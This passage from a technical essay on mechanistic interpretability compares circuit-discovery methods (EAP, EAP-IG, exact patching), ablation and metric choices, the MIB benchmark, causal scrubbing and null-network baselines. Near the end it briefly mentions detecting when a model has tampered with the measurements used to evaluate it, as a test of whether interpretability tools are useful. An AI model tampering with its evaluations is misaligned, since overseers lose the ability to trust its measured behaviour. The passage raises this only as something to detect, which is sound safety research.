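*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which inputs matter to a network. Its method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions and averages the gradient over the blends. Five blends were enough in the paper's tests. In the invented case, if the activation changes in step with the blend, its values at the five blends are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The slope is −1 at three of these values and zero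 at the other two, so the average is −0.6. Multiplying by the change of −10 gives an estimate of 6, much closer to 7.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, although exact patching sometimes did better than both. Circuits from both approximations also overlapped heavily with reference circuits from earlier causal experiments. A method can evidently find most of a known circuit and still miss something the behaviour depends on, so such overlap is weak evidence that the method works.

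EAP-IG makes it feasible to compare dozens of behaviours, but it may not work on a new one. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets, reports that approximations such as EAP did not give reasonably faithful circuits. The study used exact patching instead, and saved computation by testing only attention heads and keeping every MLP block in the circuit.

### Settings that change the answer

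By 2024, circuit researchers agreed on using patching but not on how to do it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) listed six choices that define an ablation and compared seven earlier papers, no two of which had made the same six choices.

They then re-tested the IOI circuit, whose discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Under other reasonable settings, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. Scores also varied a lot between prompts, which the original figure didn't show, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can come from a circuit that far overshoots on some prompts and fails on others.

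The circuit has 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues sorted by role. Roughly, duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that John appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from John, the subject. Name mover heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output, while negative name movers make the right answer less likely.

**Unit of analysis.** A researcher can patch whole layers, heads, neurons or learned features. Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They may be easier to interpret than heads, but they are hard to use as a standard unit because each new dictionary contains a different set of features.

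Results also depend on whether components are patched together or separately. An influential study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts patched several neighbouring MLP blocks at once and found a strong effect in the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same blocks one at a time and adding up the effects. Patching them together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects, and individual layers showed only a weak peak. The larger effect comes from the layers jointly, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to the middle layer.

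The largest recent discrepancy comes from testing components instead of edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. One test of each circuit kept only the edges the search had selected. A second kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, which is closer to what most circuit studies do. The second test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a study publishes a list of edges but tests whole components, the circuit it tests is much larger than the one it describes.

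Zhang and Nanda compared two types of corruption, replacing a word with a similar one and adding random noise to its embedding (the vector that represents it at the input). They corrupted the second "John" in IOI sentences and measured each head's effect on the probability of the right name. Replacement detected one of the three name movers, neither duplicate token head and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers, one duplicate token head and two S-inhibition heads. Noise also suggested that one duplicate token head hurts performance, although earlier evidence indicated that it helps.

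Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the indirect object. When a replacement swaps the roles of the two names, the attention swaps too. With noise, the heads give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. They called this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer replacements when a suitable word exists.

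The choice of which word to replace also matters. Patching missed most of the name movers when the second "John" was corrupted, but almost every technique found all three when the two names in the opening clause were corrupted. Swapping the repeated name changes which person is the answer, while replacing the names in the opening clause shows where the model handles names. If a standard required only that the prompt be corrupted, each team would choose which of these to test, perhaps without noticing.

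Instead of taking the replacement activation from a corrupted prompt, researchers can set the activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Zeroing removes everything the component contributed, including information shared by every prompt in the task, while averaging keeps that shared information. Miller and colleagues give the example of indirect object identification (IOI), where zero ablation tests both what makes the model output a name at all and what makes it output the right one, while mean ablation tests only the second.

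They also showed this in a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, so under that ablation the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Setting them to zero destroys the position information, which makes the edge part of the circuit. Earlier researchers had used the circuit defined by zero ablation to judge search methods that swap in activations from another input, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

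**Metric.** Measuring effects in probability can hide components that hurt performance. In Zhang and Nanda's replacement experiment, the corrupted model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. A patch can't push a probability below zero, so no head could have an effect worse than −0.03. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was about −0.027, so a head had to remove nearly all of that probability to be detected. One of the two negative name movers had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. With the logit difference, they found both.

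Probabilities also respond unevenly to changes in logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead too, because a corrupted model often strongly favours the wrong name. A patch that only damages the model can then lower that name's logit and look like a partial recovery. They recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work once the runs are done.

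**Circuit size.** Larger circuits tend to be more faithful, and the whole network is perfectly faithful to itself, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance. Another team could reasonably set either threshold differently and publish a different circuit from the same ranking of edges.

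### How unstable are circuits now?

Most of these warnings date from 2023 and 2024, and the tools have improved since. Méloux and colleagues provide the broadest recent measurement. When they computed exact patching scores for each prompt in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean for a typical edge. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean.

The average score can still be fairly precise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves an error of about 5% of the mean. But when many edges score close to the cut-off, even a small error changes which ones enter the circuit. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original one, sampling prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole search with EAP-IG. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks,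 close to the 0.58 that Rai and colleagues got from two halves of one set of prompts.

Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, two variants of EAP-IG gave greater-than circuits of 10 and 28 edges, with an overlap of 0.086. The variants differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they substituted for the ablated activations. The circuits shared only three edges out of a possible ten, and sharing all ten would have given an overlap of 0.36. Yet each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on only about 20% of prompts.

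The IOI results from the same model are harder to interpret. Those circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. They overlapped very little, but none accounted for the behaviour well, so the low overlap reflects the poor quality of these circuits more than the method at its best.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. Better estimates may help circuits reach that threshold. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method called CEAP. In tests on three tasks and four GPT-2 and Pythia models, its circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those of EAP-IG and about as faithful. Some of the instability therefore came from the approximation, not the network.

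A strict threshold on overlap could also reject good results. Makou and colleagues ran their search 75 times, drawing the tokens to be copied from common or rare parts of the vocabulary. The circuits had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where direct ablations had already shown that the rules used different components, the tests found the difference. The usual explanation for their main result is redundancy. If two edges can each do the same job, a search that removes edges one at a time will keep whichever it tests later.

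So a standard experiment should include resampling as well as fixed settings, to show how much a circuit varies by chance. When two circuits differ, it should also test each one on the prompts used to find the other before anyone concludes that they are two mechanisms. Little of this is routine yet. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) still warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice of metric can reverse the ranking of components.

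### When other heads take over

Redundancy causes a more basic problem, because intervening on one component can change what others do. When researchers ablate a name mover head in IOI, backup name movers that previously did little start copying Mary's name instead. Another study found similar compensation and named it the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that study's estimate that the backup makes up for about 70% of the loss.

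This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head adds 2 to the logit difference and has backups, while another adds 1 and has none. Ablating the stronger head lowers the logit difference by only 0.6, because the backups restore 1.4. Ablating the weaker one lowers it by the full 1, so the weaker head looks more important.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice, so backups rarely hide an important head completely. Backups are a bigger problem for comparing two behaviours than for finding the main heads, because a behaviour with many backups will appear to depend on its heads less than it does.

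Removing a head together with its backups would show the head's full effect, but researchers don't know in advance which heads are the backups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and a head may have more than one backup. It is also unclear whether backups belong in the circuit. The behaviour doesn't depend on them while the name movers work, so a circuit without them can pass a test of sufficiency. But if researchers remove that circuit, the backups may keep the behaviour going, in which case the circuit fails a test of necessity.

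Negative heads distort the total in a different way, because a circuit with half of the helpful heads and no negative heads can match or exceed the full model's score. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. A partial remedy is to compare the model's whole output distribution before and after patching, so that a deviation in either direction counts against the circuit. However, this comparison also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour.

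### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt at a common standard. It fixes the tasks, models, prompt pairs and metrics, and has two public leaderboards. Final scores come from a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

The benchmark has four main tasks: IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check a method's results against that circuit.

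**Circuit localisation.** In one track, methods compete to find circuits. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and the benchmark calculates faithfulness for each:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, which the benchmark summarises in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and it rewards circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it also penalises circuits that do better than the model. Earlier papers had often mixed up these two goals. A low CMD is better:

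| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending the prompts | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, blending internal activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended prompts does best on average across all tasks. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the other methods only approximate it. It was slow enough that they ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges at once. Backups would cause this kind of failure.

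Corrupted prompts clearly beat mean ablation, but the benchmark also uses corrupted prompts to evaluate the circuits, which favours methods that search in the same way. Given what Miller and colleagues found, any benchmark will favour some kind of ablation. The ranking doesn't show that mean ablation is worse for other purposes.

The two areas also give little weight to small circuits. Circuit size runs from 0 to 100% of the edges on a linear scale, so circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges account for only a twentieth of the range. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges or fewer and everything at 5% or more, its CMD would be about 0.035, almost as good as the leading scores for IOI in GPT-2 small. Researchers usually want circuits with 1–2% of the edges, so they would need to look at the individual points of the curve as well.

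In the other track, **causal variable localisation**, the task is to find a specific intermediate quantity inside the model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that contains this variable and proposes where the network stores it. The benchmark then changes the variable in both the algorithm and the network and compares their answers. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, while 30 + 47 doesn't. If the algorithm adds 17 and 25 using the carry from 30 + 47, it gets 32 instead of 42. If the proposed location is correct, patching it from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should make the network answer 32 too.

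This track also includes RAVEL, a dataset about the country, continent and language of cities. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in activation space by training on the proposed algorithm, was the best of the original methods. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. In Gemma, the success rates for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, averaged over layers, were 79% for alignment search, 56% for ordinary dimensions and 48% for autoencoder features. These results count against using autoencoder features as the common unit, at least for variables that researchers can name in advance.

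No method found the carried 1 convincingly. In Gemma, the results were at chance. The model may not use such a variable, or may store it in a form these methods can't detect.

A shared task in 2025 drew four teams with ten methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains on both tracks. One team averaged the scores of several search methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, up from 1.85 with EAP-IG. A CPR that far above 1 means that the circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the full model does, so the result shows that the method finds helpful edges, not that it reproduces the model.

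Another team resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples. This method had good CMD scores on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Arad and colleagues found no method clearly best, and they didn't compare how much computation each one needed.

On the variable track, new ways of transforming activations beat alignment search. They raised the average success rate for identifying a city's continent in Llama from 75% to 84%. Some of these transformations are non-linear, and Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible one can learn a variable the model doesn't use. The carried 1 remained hard to find. The one new method tested on it scored 53%, and alignment search scored 54%.

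MIB standardizes many of the choices that made earlier circuit studies impossible to compare, including the prompts, the corruption, the metric and the way to count circuit size across different units. Most entries in its circuit track use heads and MLP blocks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which ran its own method on the benchmark, notes that these units are coarser than the neurons it mainly studies. MIB also evaluates only how well methods locate components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that hardly anyone has benchmarked the next step, explaining what the components do, and proposes a first test of whether AI agents can do it.

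Mueller and colleagues designed their metrics to compare search methods, not individual circuits. A programme of repeated experiments needs to compare many behaviours using one fixed method. MIB's materials could support a small programme of this kind, but only IOI has results in all four models. GPT-2 small scores at most 9% on any of the other main tasks, and Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic circuit experiments because those models split numbers into single digits.

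## Testing whether an explanation is right

A patching experiment produces a list of components and connections, but an explanation also includes claims about what they do. In the IOI study, for instance, Wang and colleagues claimed that some heads detect the repeated name and that others copy the remaining name to the output. A faithfulness score tests whether the listed heads are enough to produce the behaviour, but not whether these descriptions are right. To combine explanations from many studies, researchers need a common test for accepting them, and that test has to cover the descriptions too.

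### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes such a test, which became the shared method of REMIX. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as two graphs. One represents the model's actual computation, split into parts such as attention heads. The other, called the interpretation, consists of simple calculations that a person can follow. The researcher then matches each calculation to the part of the model that supposedly performs it. Under the hypothesis, unmatched parts of the model are irrelevant to the behaviour.

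Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that reads three numbers and predicts whether a label is true or false. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the two answers with an "or". Part C and the third number don't matter. This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap:

- While the model reads (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
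- The researcher can replace C's activation with its activation on any other input.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict about as well after the swaps as before. If A instead checks whether the first number is greater than 6, it responds differently to 5 and 8, so swapping one for the other will worsen some predictions.

The algorithm makes as many permitted swaps as it can in a single run. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each step, it randomly chooses a new input from those the hypothesis treats as equivalent. In one of Redwood Research's experiments, a run combined activations from up to 51 different inputs.

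The replacement activations come from real inputs because the hypothesis is only that a part carries no relevant information, not that the model could work without that part.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account of the method, express the result as the share of the loss recovered. Loss measures how bad the model's predictions are, and the zero point of the scale is the loss when someone shuffles the correct labels:

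recovery = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − full model's loss)

In a made-up example, the full model has a loss of 0.1, shuffling raises it to 2.1, and scrubbing raises it to 0.5. The recovery is then (2.1 − 0.5) / (2.1 − 0.1) = 80%.

This scale is easy to misread because a confident model scored against shuffled labels does worse than an uninformed guess. Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The main claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open parentheses as closed ones, and the third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The hypothesis recovered 88% when it also specified where the first two heads get their information, 84% when it did so for the third head,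 and 72% when it did so for all three.

The scrubbed model has a loss of 1.22, even though this counts as a recovery of 72%. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, and always predicting that probability, without looking at the sequence, would give a loss of only 0.57. The scrubbed model remains very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to its loss.

### Why a false hypothesis can pass

The recovery fell as the claims became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. This gives vague hypotheses an advantage. In the extreme case, a researcher claims that every part of the model and every detail of the input matters. This permits no swaps, so the recovery is exactly 100% even though the claim explains nothing. Chan and colleagues prefer specific explanations, other things being equal, but don't define how to measure specificity. Without such a measure, we can't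 rank a recovery of 90% in one study against 80% in another.

The same problem affects Redwood Research's other main result, on induction in a two-layer language model. The usual account of induction recovered only 35%. After several changes, such as letting the induction heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, it recovered 86%. Redwood Research thought such a precise hypothesis would have been much harder to find without the method. But most of the changes also made the hypothesis more permissive by letting information flow through extra pathways, so the increase overstates the gain in understanding.

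Even a specific hypothesis can pass when it is false:

- If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't tell which of them a component detects.
- If the hypothesis leaves out components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers in IOI, the omission can inflate the recovery, as it does a faithfulness score.
- If errors in opposite directions cancel, the average can look perfect, again as with faithfulness scores. Checking the loss on each input would expose this.

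Some tests also aren't possible with the available data. A swap needs another input with the same property, but the dataset may contain only one text with a given name at three particular positions. The basic method requires exact matches, so it can't swap activations for a continuous quantity, such as a proportion, when the values are close but not equal.

To catch omissions, Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If a researcher has left out the negative name movers, the adversary adds them and the score changes. Redwood also experimented with penalising larger explanations, which would count against the claim that everything matters.

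The developers of causal scrubbing became less sure how to interpret its scores. A few months later, one of them commented on the original post that scores around 95% would have suggested the explanations were basically correct, but it was unclear how much the actual, lower scores were worth. In a later review, Shlegeris still thought the method was the most reasonable measure of how much someone has explained, "by a pretty large margin", but he saw its core contribution as negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability. He suspected that few people had built on it because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked fairly well on toy models and that an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up, so good explanations can pass, at least in very small networks.

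### Dead salmon

Shuffling labels is one way to define a score of zero. Another is to run the whole analysis on a network with nothing to find. In a similar, well-known demonstration from neuroscience in 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because the researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for testing many regions at once.

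*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. In each case, a method gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing:

- **Saliency maps** can look convincing after someone randomises the weights.
- **Probes**, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, can recover that property from random networks with high accuracy.
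- **Sparse autoencoders** find apparently interpretable features in random transformers.
- **Circuit discovery** finds several incompatible explanations of small random networks.
- **Causal abstraction**, which matches a simple algorithm to a network's internal states and tests the match by intervening on both, can in general find a match in random networks too.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how this happens with saliency maps. Many of the maps were nearly identical before and after randomisation, and many resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps matched their expectations whether or not the maps reflected anything about the model.

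The remedy in *The Dead Salmons* is to compare the real network with a set of null networks, which keep the architecture but not the learned computation. The researcher applies the same method to each of them and calculates:

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of null networks)

A small p means the score would be unusual if there were nothing to find. With 20 null networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

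*The Dead Salmons* tried this with probes, using 100 null networks for each of three properties. Two of the experiments used BERT, an older language model, and the other used a small Pythia model:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with null networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review, BERT | Every layer does better | No layer does significantly better |
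| Parts of speech, BERT | Layers do better | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place, Pythia | Even the input embeddings do better | The final layers do significantly better |

Without the null networks, the sentiment probes would have looked like strong evidence that BERT computes sentiment. Words such as "awful" are already in the input, and enough of that information survives random layers for a probe to find it, though this doesn't show that BERT's own layers lack the information. Null networks let a researcher separate what the model computed from what was already in its input.

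The type of null network matters. In the geography experiment, the null networks kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. If the null networks had also used random embeddings, the comparison would have attributed information from the embeddings to the trained layers. Other options include randomising a single block, rotating the activations, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained version of the same model.

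The right comparison is less obvious for circuits. GPT-2 small with random weights should have almost no preference for "Mary" over "John". A faithfulness score divides by the size of that preference, so it would mostly amplify noise. Random circuits of the same size in the trained model, which Mueller and colleagues included in their benchmark, give a more useful comparison for this score. But this comparison only tests whether the search chose components better than chance, not whether those components do what the researcher says they do.

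### Explanation as statistical inference

Beating a null network is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges. It proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, much like the estimated effect of a drug. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The questions can include what the network would do if someone changed a particular activation. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error:

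error of an explanation = average, over the questions, of the distance between its answer and the network's answer

If even the best explanation has a large error, the researchers considered the wrong kind of explanation, perhaps by only allowing ones made of whole attention heads. If the best explanation changes with the sample of prompts, they should report that uncertainty. But a larger sample doesn't help them choose between explanations that are equally good. Statisticians call a problem identifiable if it has only one best answer, and *The Dead Salmons* argues that most of the common interpretability problems aren't identifiable.

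Its example is a tiny network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Suppose a researcher tests circuits by setting everything outside them to zero. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are the same size, and it rules out the circuit with both, which is the only complete description.

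Additional interventions can rule out the circuits that contain only A or only B. If the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is. The circuit with only B leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts an output of 0 when X is 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. It is easy to see which interventions to add in this network, but finding them is a large part of the work in a language model with backup heads.

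### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They distinguished two research strategies. Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret what it computes. They need to know whether only one circuit works, and whether that circuit has only one interpretation. Others start with an algorithm and look for where the network implements it. They need to know whether only one algorithm fits, and whether it fits in only one place.

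The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each circuit they kept, they listed the ways its neurons could act as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and still match the activations.

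They also tested two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. To count as a match, an algorithm had to pass, without errors, a swapping test like MIB's test for the carried 1.

| What they counted in one XOR network | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduce the behaviour perfectly | 85 |
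| Consistent interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Algorithms that match perfectly, out of two tested | 2 |
| Perfect placements of those algorithms in the network | 159 |

The answer to all four questions was no. In total, the 85 circuits had more than 45,000 interpretations.

Larger networks allowed many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the larger circuits to save time. The median number of placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

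These numbers are higher than the number of distinct accounts of the network. For example, the search counts a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection as two. The result for the algorithms is more troubling, because the two algorithms use different intermediate steps and both pass the strict swapping test.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model must fit an enormous number of tasks into its weights, so it might allow fewer explanations of each. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The two greater-than circuits in Llama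 that shared only three edges may be another case of one behavior with several explanations, though neither was a perfect match.

### Hypotheses that could fail

Tests of fit have a weakness that more data won't remove: researchers can choose a claim so loose that almost any result agrees with it. Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020 that interpretability relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too little on falsifiable hypotheses, meaning claims that a possible result could prove wrong. They show how to improve one in four steps:

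1. **Very weak.** Neurons that respond to specific features are the foundation of how networks function. "Foundation" is so vague that no result could contradict this.
2. **Weak.** If such neurons are important, they should exist. This could turn out false, but finding some wouldn't show that the network uses them.
3. **Average.** If they are necessary for the best accuracy, removing them should lower it.
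4. **Strong.** Removing neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how strongly each neuron prefers curves. If the network instead relies on patterns across many neurons, removing those patterns should do more damage.

The strong version includes a rival explanation and a result that would favour the rival. Many circuit studies reach the average version because they remove components and measure the damage, but they don't state a rival explanation.

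Leavitt and Morcos also point out that removing a neuron from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn it. They had earlier trained image classifiers with a penalty against neurons that respond more strongly to some classes of image than to others. The networks mostly did as well without such neurons, and sometimes better. Researchers could therefore describe these neurons accurately without learning much about why the networks work.

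In May 2026, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, added two requirements to falsifiability. A method should be reproducible, so that it finds the same mechanism again across runs and small changes, and it should predict what the model will do in new conditions. They rated four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
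|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of these methods meets all three requirements. Concept bottleneck models are networks that must predict concepts chosen by experts before they give an answer, so an expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves. They did well in a study of knee X-rays, but the concepts rarely transfer to other tasks. Sparse autoencoders don't meet the reproducibility requirement because their features depend on the data used to train them. In one case, a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

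Lee and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement and give no scoring procedure, so another team might rate several of the maybes differently. The table has no row for circuits. The rating for probes shows why reproducibility is not enough, because the sentiment probes in *The Dead Salmons* would reproducibly detect sentiment in random networks.

Prediction matters most when two explanations fit all the existing data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could represent "doctor" or "male". Only the "doctor" reading would mean that the model is biased, but both readings fit every training sentence. A sentence about a female doctor would separate them, while repeating the analysis or using causal scrubbing on the original data could not.

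### Is one right explanation necessary?

Some researchers would accept several explanations of the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation only needs to help people predict or control the network.

But rival circuits often agree only on the tests that someone has run. In the network with two copies of X, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B agree on every ordinary input but disagree when someone sets A to 1. Anyone who plans to edit the network needs to know which circuit, if either, is right. If a serious search finds no test that separates the explanations, it is reasonable to accept several, and *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole set.

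A realist, who thinks the network runs one particular algorithm, might object that at most one explanation in the set is true. *The Dead Salmons* replies that even a realist needs evidence to identify it. Simplicity helps when one explanation is much shorter than the rest, but it didn't identify a unique explanation in the XOR experiments.

Shlegeris no longer expects faithful explanations of realistic models, so he thinks researchers who study model internals should measure whether their techniques help with practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They collected unexpected behaviours of language models, edited the prompts and had AI agents predict what would change. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better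 than agents that read only the transcript.

Tests of usefulness still need a baseline. If Karvonen and colleagues had tested only the agents with tools, any correct predictions might have looked like evidence for the tools. These tests also don't show whether each explanation is right, which a collection of explanations depends on. A tool might help detect tampering even if half of its explanations were wrong, and other researchers wouldn't know which half to build on.

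### A minimum set of checks

No single one of these works sets a complete standard, but together they support six checks. For the IOI circuit, they would look like this:

1. **Write down a prediction and a rival before testing.** If the name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, forcing them to attend to "John" should favour "John". If they instead favour the name that appears once, it should not.
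2. **Test the descriptions along with the list of heads.** Swap activations between all prompts that are equivalent according to the explanation. Report the losses for each prompt as well as the average recovery, and how many swaps the explanation permitted.
3. **Let someone else add what is missing.** If including the negative name movers changes the score substantially, the original explanation was incomplete.
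4. **Run the same analysis where there should be nothing to find.** For the list of heads, this could mean random circuits of the same size. For a probe that reads the repeated name, it could mean networks with randomised layers.
5. **Look for other explanations that do as well.** Repeat the search with other samples and settings, then look for an intervention on which the results disagree. If none turns up, report all of them.
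6. **Predict something new.** Use names, sentence structures and interventions that played no part in finding the circuit.

Most of these checks take little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons*, several kinds of null network need no retraining and at most one extra forward pass, and researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already saved. Causal scrubbing can take much more compute, because in the worst case the amount needed grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. The search for rival explanations has no natural end in a large model, so a shared standard would have to specify how long to look.

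*The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. A researcher browsing attention patterns for ideas doesn't need to run 20 null networks, but should do so before presenting one of those ideas as a finding.

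## Comparing results across phenomena

Even when every explanation passes these checks, the proposal is worth much more if early explanations make later ones easier. Otherwise researchers would have to explain each behaviour separately, and a large model has far too many for that.

### Does the work get easier?

A commenter on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 forum post about the IOI paper, doubted that detailed mechanistic explanations would extend from cases like IOI to complicated ones like deception. When the post's author asked what evidence would count in favour of such explanations, the commenter answered that the amount of work should be "sublinear in the range of examples you want to understand". The alternative is that explaining new behaviours doesn't get easier, either because each is an unrelated problem or because the easy ones run out.

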